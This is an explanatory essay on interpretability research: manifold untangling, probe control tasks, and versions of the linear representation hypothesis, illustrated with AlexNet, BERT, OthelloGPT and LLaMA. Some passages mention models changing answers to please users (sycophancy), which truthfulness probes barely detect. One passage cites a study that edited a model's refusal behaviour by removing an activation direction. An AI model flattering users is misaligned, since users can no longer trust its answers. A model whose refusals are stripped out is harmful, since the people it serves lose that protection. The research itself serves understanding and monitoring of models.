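The changes in geometry help explain the increase in capacity. For the photographs that best represented their class, AlexNet reduced the effective dimension from above 80 in the early layers to about 20, and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. For large, high-dimensional balls, capacity is roughly (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the radius and D the dimension. By this formula, the fall in dimension alone would quadruple capacity, while the fall in radius alone would less than double it. Cohen and colleagues also concluded that dimension mattered more.

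Most of the gain in capacity came in the last layers, and dimension rose in the middle of the network before falling. Setting negative activities to zero usually increased dimension, while pooling neighbouring units reduced it. Combinations of these operations improved capacity only with trained weights, and an untrained AlexNet barely improved it. This seems to conflict with the MNIST result, but handwritten digits vary far less than photographs, and a probe of the raw pixels already got 92% of them right.

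Speech networks can be used to test whether untangling extends beyond the categories a network is trained on. Stephenson and colleagues treated different speakers' recordings of the same word as one manifold. In a network trained to recognise words, the words became easier to separate through the layers, while the speakers became harder to separate than in the untrained network. Training the same architecture to recognise speakers made the speakers easier to separate.

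They also studied Deep Speech 2, which untangled words even though it learns to transcribe speech one character at a time and never receives word labels. Capacity reached 1.4 times the baseline across all time steps and 3.6 times at the best single step. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to the categories a network is trained to output, although spelling and word identity are closely related.

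*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) examines BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, and several similar models. Capacity for words and for parts of speech rose through the layers when the word was hidden, but fell when it was visible. This makes sense, because a visible word is easy to identify at the input, and later layers mix in information from its context. For words that can be several parts of speech, though, the parts of speech became more separable even when the word was visible.

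Artificial networks untangle their inputs, but mainly along the distinctions their training requires them to make. Other distinctions may become more tangled.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

The BERT study also found a problem with ordinary probes. With visible words, a linear classifier fitted to 80% of the data identified parts of speech better in later layers, but one fitted to only 10% did worse in later layers. The activations were the same in both cases, so whether later layers appeared better or worse depended on how much data the classifier was fitted to.

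Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word a random tag, so "dog" might always be tag 7 and "run" always tag 31. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested probes of ELMo, a language model with two main layers, on a part-of-speech task with 45 tags.

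| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The small neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the meaningless one, which is a strong argument for linear probes. The comparison between layers is more troubling, because the first layer looks slightly better by accuracy but the second looks better by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which lets the probe use it as a shortcut. They conclude that a probe's results depend on its own capacity as well as on the representation it is given.

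A control task closely resembles a capacity measurement. Each word's appearances in different contexts form a manifold, and the probe must sort these manifolds by random labels. In capacity theory, success shows that the words are untangled, whereas Hewitt and Liang take it as a warning that a part-of-speech probe may be relying on word identity. Both readings can be right, but the second means that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this, finding that control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes read a randomly initialised model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that control tasks are unnaturally easy, because they remove ambiguity and a simple lookup table can solve them.

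Control tasks also cannot detect a misleading cue in the real task's data. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes linear probes trained on digits whose background texture always matched the digit. The probes learned to recognise textures, so across ten representations, including raw pixels and untrained networks, they averaged 98.7% accuracy when texture and digit agreed and 0.5% when they conflicted.

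A better safeguard is to test the probe on data where the likely cues have changed, as Hung and colleagues did by moving and resizing their objects. Language probes often do badly on such tests. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to judge writers' proficiency in a foreign language from their texts. The probes' agreement with the official grades, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 on new texts from the same collections and 0.379 on collections left out of training. On the unfamiliar collections, they barely beat a model that used only the lengths of texts, sentences and words.

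A network may have a general representation even when a probe fails to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and transferred well among definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to please a user.

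*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) treats similar failures as evidence against a universal truth signal. Ying and colleagues disagree, because one linear probe trained on all their kinds of data together did well on every kind. This shows that a shared direction exists and that narrower training had failed to find it. But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind on which they tested it, so its success does not show that it would work on a new kind of lie.

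## Is the linear representation hypothesis the same claim?

Whether the linear representation hypothesis is the same claim as untangling depends on the version of the hypothesis. Researchers who say that a network has a direction for truth may mean that a weighted sum of its activities separates true statements from false ones. They may also mean that adding one fixed vector to its activities changes "false" to "true". The hypothesis covers both meanings and several others, but untangling requires only that such a weighted sum exist.

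### Versions of the hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its best-known form. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word, though they do not commit to one definition. A representation is linear if each feature has its own direction Wᵢ and the network's activity is the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

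where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. A feature can be a complicated function of the input. Only the step from features to activity has to be linear.

Their main reason for expecting this resembles DiCarlo and Cox's reason for choosing a linear readout. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that stored more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. One network stored five features in two dimensions, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A space with many dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger networks use such directions to store extra features. The drawback is interference, because one active feature looks like slight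 activity in others.

Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* prompted a distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, and a weak form, that they represent some features this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find counterexamples to the strong form. They consider the weak form almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a feature not represented as a direction isn't one of the "some". Smith later wrote that the essay should have called the strong view wrong, but still thought it fair to say that linear directions are often easy to find.

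Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims about a concept.

| Form | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | Differences between paired words share a direction | "queen" − "king" is parallel to "woman" − "man" |
| Measurement | A linear probe can predict the concept | A probe tells French text from English |
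| Intervention | Adding a vector changes this concept and no other | The output switches from English to French |

Untangling is closest to the measurement form. At a language model's final layer, Park and colleagues show how the three forms fit together. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, has a vector γ for each word, and gives each possible next word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). It follows that

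log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

The difference between the two word vectors therefore acts as the weights of a probe on λ. If other male-female word pairs differ in the same direction, the same weights work for them too, apart from scale. Park and colleagues turn these weights into a vector that can be added to λ by multiplying them by the inverse of the word vectors' covariance matrix. This changes how angles are measured, with the aim that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles.

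Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2 language model. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up much better than the differences between random words. When they added the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. Adding more of the vector pushed "king" out of the top five.

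This is good evidence for directions at the final layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematics does not extend to earlier layers. They also cite work showing that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly at right angles to each other anyway, which weakens the evidence from angles between concepts.

### A probe is not a displacement

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A probe's weights w turn an activation h into a number, w·h. A displacement v turns one activation into another, h + v. Computers store both w and v as lists of the same length, so they are easy to confuse. But if a change of coordinates replaces h with Ah, the displacement becomes Av, while the weights must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same number.

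The three-neuron example, whose readout has weights (1, 1, −2), shows why this matters. In pose 1, turning A into B means moving from (0,0,0) to (0,1,0), a displacement of (0,1,0). In pose 2, it means moving from (1,1,1) to (1,0,0), a displacement of (0,−1,−1). The cosine of the angle between these displacements is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so they point in largely opposite directions. Yet the readout rises by 1 both times:

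(1, 1, −2) · (0, 1, 0) = 1

(1, 1, −2) · (0, −1, −1) = −1 + 2 = 1

An object can therefore be untangled without any constant direction for its identity.

Adding the pose 1 displacement to A in pose 2 gives (1,2,1). No image produces this pattern, but its readout is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so it is classified as B. An experimenter who checked only the readout would think the edit had worked. Other neurons that receive the same three signals might respond quite differently to (1,2,1) than to a pattern produced by an image of B.

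If the experimenter records the third neuron in units half as large, its values double. The pose 2 displacement becomes (0,−1,−2), the readout's weights become (1, 1, −1), and the readout still rises by 1. But the cosine between the two displacements changes from −0.71 to −0.45, although the neurons' activity has not changed. Yao and colleagues object to cosines because they depend on a choice of scale that the hypothesis does not supply. Whether two displacements are parallel does not depend on the units, and these two are not parallel.

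A constant displacement does not guarantee untangling either. A single neuron's activity could be 0 for A and 1 for B in pose 1, and 2 for A and 3 for B in pose 2. Changing A to B adds 1 in both poses, but no threshold separates A's values (0 and 2) from B's (1 and 3), because pose and identity move the activity along the same axis. Elhage and colleagues' formula does guarantee a linear readout if identity's direction is not a linear combination of the other features' directions.

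Researchers often move between the two objects without saying so. Yao and colleagues give the example of a study of refusal, a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests. The study used one estimated vector both as a displacement, where its length matters, and as a line to remove from the activations, where only its orientation matters. Both edits worked, but they support different claims. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses one vector both to raise the probability of an attribute and, with a threshold, to decide which objects have it. This is legitimate because Xiong first adopts Park and colleagues' way of measuring angles, which connects the two uses.

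### Choosing the feature

Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. The clearest example comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. OthelloGPT is a small network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activity, but linear probes did poorly.

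Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black, white or empty.

| Probe | First of eight stages (%) | Fifth stage (%) | Best stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
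| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained nearly the same figures for "mine" and "yours". The pattern makes sense because colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, like the tangle in the three-neuron example. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn, and a weighted sum of "mine" and "black's turn" cannot express that. The 75% score is about what a probe would get by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest, since about half the squares are empty on average during a game.

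A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong feature, and someone defending the linear representation hypothesis can keep looking for a better one. Someone defending the untangling theory is less able to do this, because the theory's feature, object identity, is specified in advance. If a hyperplane in IT could separate images only by some other property, and not by the objects in them, the theory would be wrong.

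The choice of data matters too. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" on one test, but under 30% on a larger one. In two language models, a linear map could take countries to their capitals but not companies to their chief executives, although the models had learned both kinds of fact well. This difference seemed to depend on how often the names appeared together in the training data.

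Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name a model, a location inside it, a feature and a set of inputs. The model has formed a linear representation of the feature if some weights W and constants b satisfy

E[ℓ(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε

where h is the activity at that location, y is the feature's true value, ℓ is the penalty for an error, E is the average over the inputs and ε is the tolerated error. The untangling theory fits this template well. Its model is the ventral stream, its location is IT, its feature is object identity, and its inputs are images of objects across changes in position, size, pose and lighting.

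### Middle layers

Alain and Bengio's probes of an image classifier improved almost all the way to the last layer, but linear structure in language models is often clearest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues review a study that tested six properties, including hallucination, persuasion and sycophancy, in a 28-layer model. Both probes and added vectors worked best at the 15th layer. For sentiment, both also peaked in the middle layers and then declined, while probes for places and dates stopped improving about halfway through.

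Lee and colleagues treat the reason for the middle-layer peak as an open problem, especially since the theory behind linear representations is strongest for the final layer. Part of the reason may be that an image classifier has to output the classes that the probes test, whereas a language model has to output the next word, so its final layer needs to keep sentiment easy to read only where it affects that word. If so, the peak is compatible with untangling, provided "untangled" refers to the distinctions the network must make at its output.

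Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, offer a version of the hypothesis that closely resembles untangling. A language model's output layer gives every word a score, and they define a concept as the region of activation space where one word has the highest score. They prove that a hyperplane can separate any two of these regions. This is true of any output layer that computes scores as weighted sums, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence of learning. Separability is more informative for a category such as "pet", which combines the regions of several words, because a hyperplane is not guaranteed to separate it from another category.

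### Circles and spirals

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. The researchers were looking for features that no rotation could split into two independent features, or into features that never occur together, and the circles were among the best candidates.

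Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the model's activity to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the layer's activity to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity with activity from a prompt about the other day.

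The circles are a serious problem for the strong form if a feature has to be one-dimensional. "The next day" also has no constant displacement. If the days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday differ in direction by 154 degrees, which makes them almost opposite.

The circle is an advantage for a linear readout. If the days lay along a straight line, Wednesday would fall between Tuesday and Thursday, and no threshold could single it out. On the circle, the days are the corners of a heptagon, and a linear boundary can separate any one day from the other six. But by the formula behind manifold capacity, a readout limited to this plane can make only 44 of the 128 possible groupings. For example, it could tell weekends from weekdays but could not separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

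Lee and colleagues also list 2025 studies that found spirals in representations of numbers in addition problems and of the periodic table. Curvature alone does not tangle these representations either, but their exact shape can. In a plain corkscrew that turns once every ten numbers, 15 would lie halfway between 5 and 25, so no hyperplane could separate it from the other numbers. Extra dimensions or a slower second rotation would make that separation possible.

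Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a circle is a two-dimensional linear feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, writes that the earlier definition conflated two ideas. In his view, the hypothesis requires features to combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, but they can have any dimension. Each day can then have its own ray from the origin, and the rays together form a continuous family. Engels and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the circle's radius tracks the feature's intensity and the overall shape is closer to a cone. They accept that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

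The reply is reasonable, and evidence could still refute the revised hypothesis. Lee and colleagues, for example, cite recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers. Scaling such an activation would change which position it represents, but under the hypothesis it should only make the feature stronger. However, any set of activations fits inside a flat subspace with enough dimensions, so the revised hypothesis is a weak claim unless the number of dimensions is small.

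### Does the network use the direction?

Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a feature is linearly readable, but showing that the rest of the network relies on it requires an intervention.

Nanda and colleagues ran such a test on OthelloGPT. In 1,000 game positions, they chose a disc to flip and added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector to the network's activity at each layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting wrong moves and missing ones as errors. The intervention reduced the average from 2.723 errors per position to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 achieved by an earlier method that repeatedly adjusted the activity using a nonlinear probe. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

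These results are strong evidence that the network uses the directions to choose its moves. It probably also has other ways of finding legal moves, because in the second half of the game it often computed them at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could decode the full board.

The intervention also used a probe's weights as a displacement. This worked, but the probe's accuracy did not guarantee that it would. In the three-neuron example, adding one sixth of the readout's weights to A in pose 1 raises the readout by 1, enough to turn A into B. But the resulting pattern, (⅙, ⅙, −⅓), is impossible because no neuron can have negative activity. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), which describes the evidence for linear directions as overwhelming, adds that a direction estimated from limited data may also reflect other properties that happened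 to vary with the intended one.

Park and colleagues included a control for such side effects. Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king", and adding a vector for French or Spanish left both roughly unchanged. But at the final layer these odds depend directly on weighted sums of the activity, so no later processing could discard the edit or be disrupted by it. The Othello result is more informative about whether the network uses the representation, because the edited activity still had to pass through later layers.
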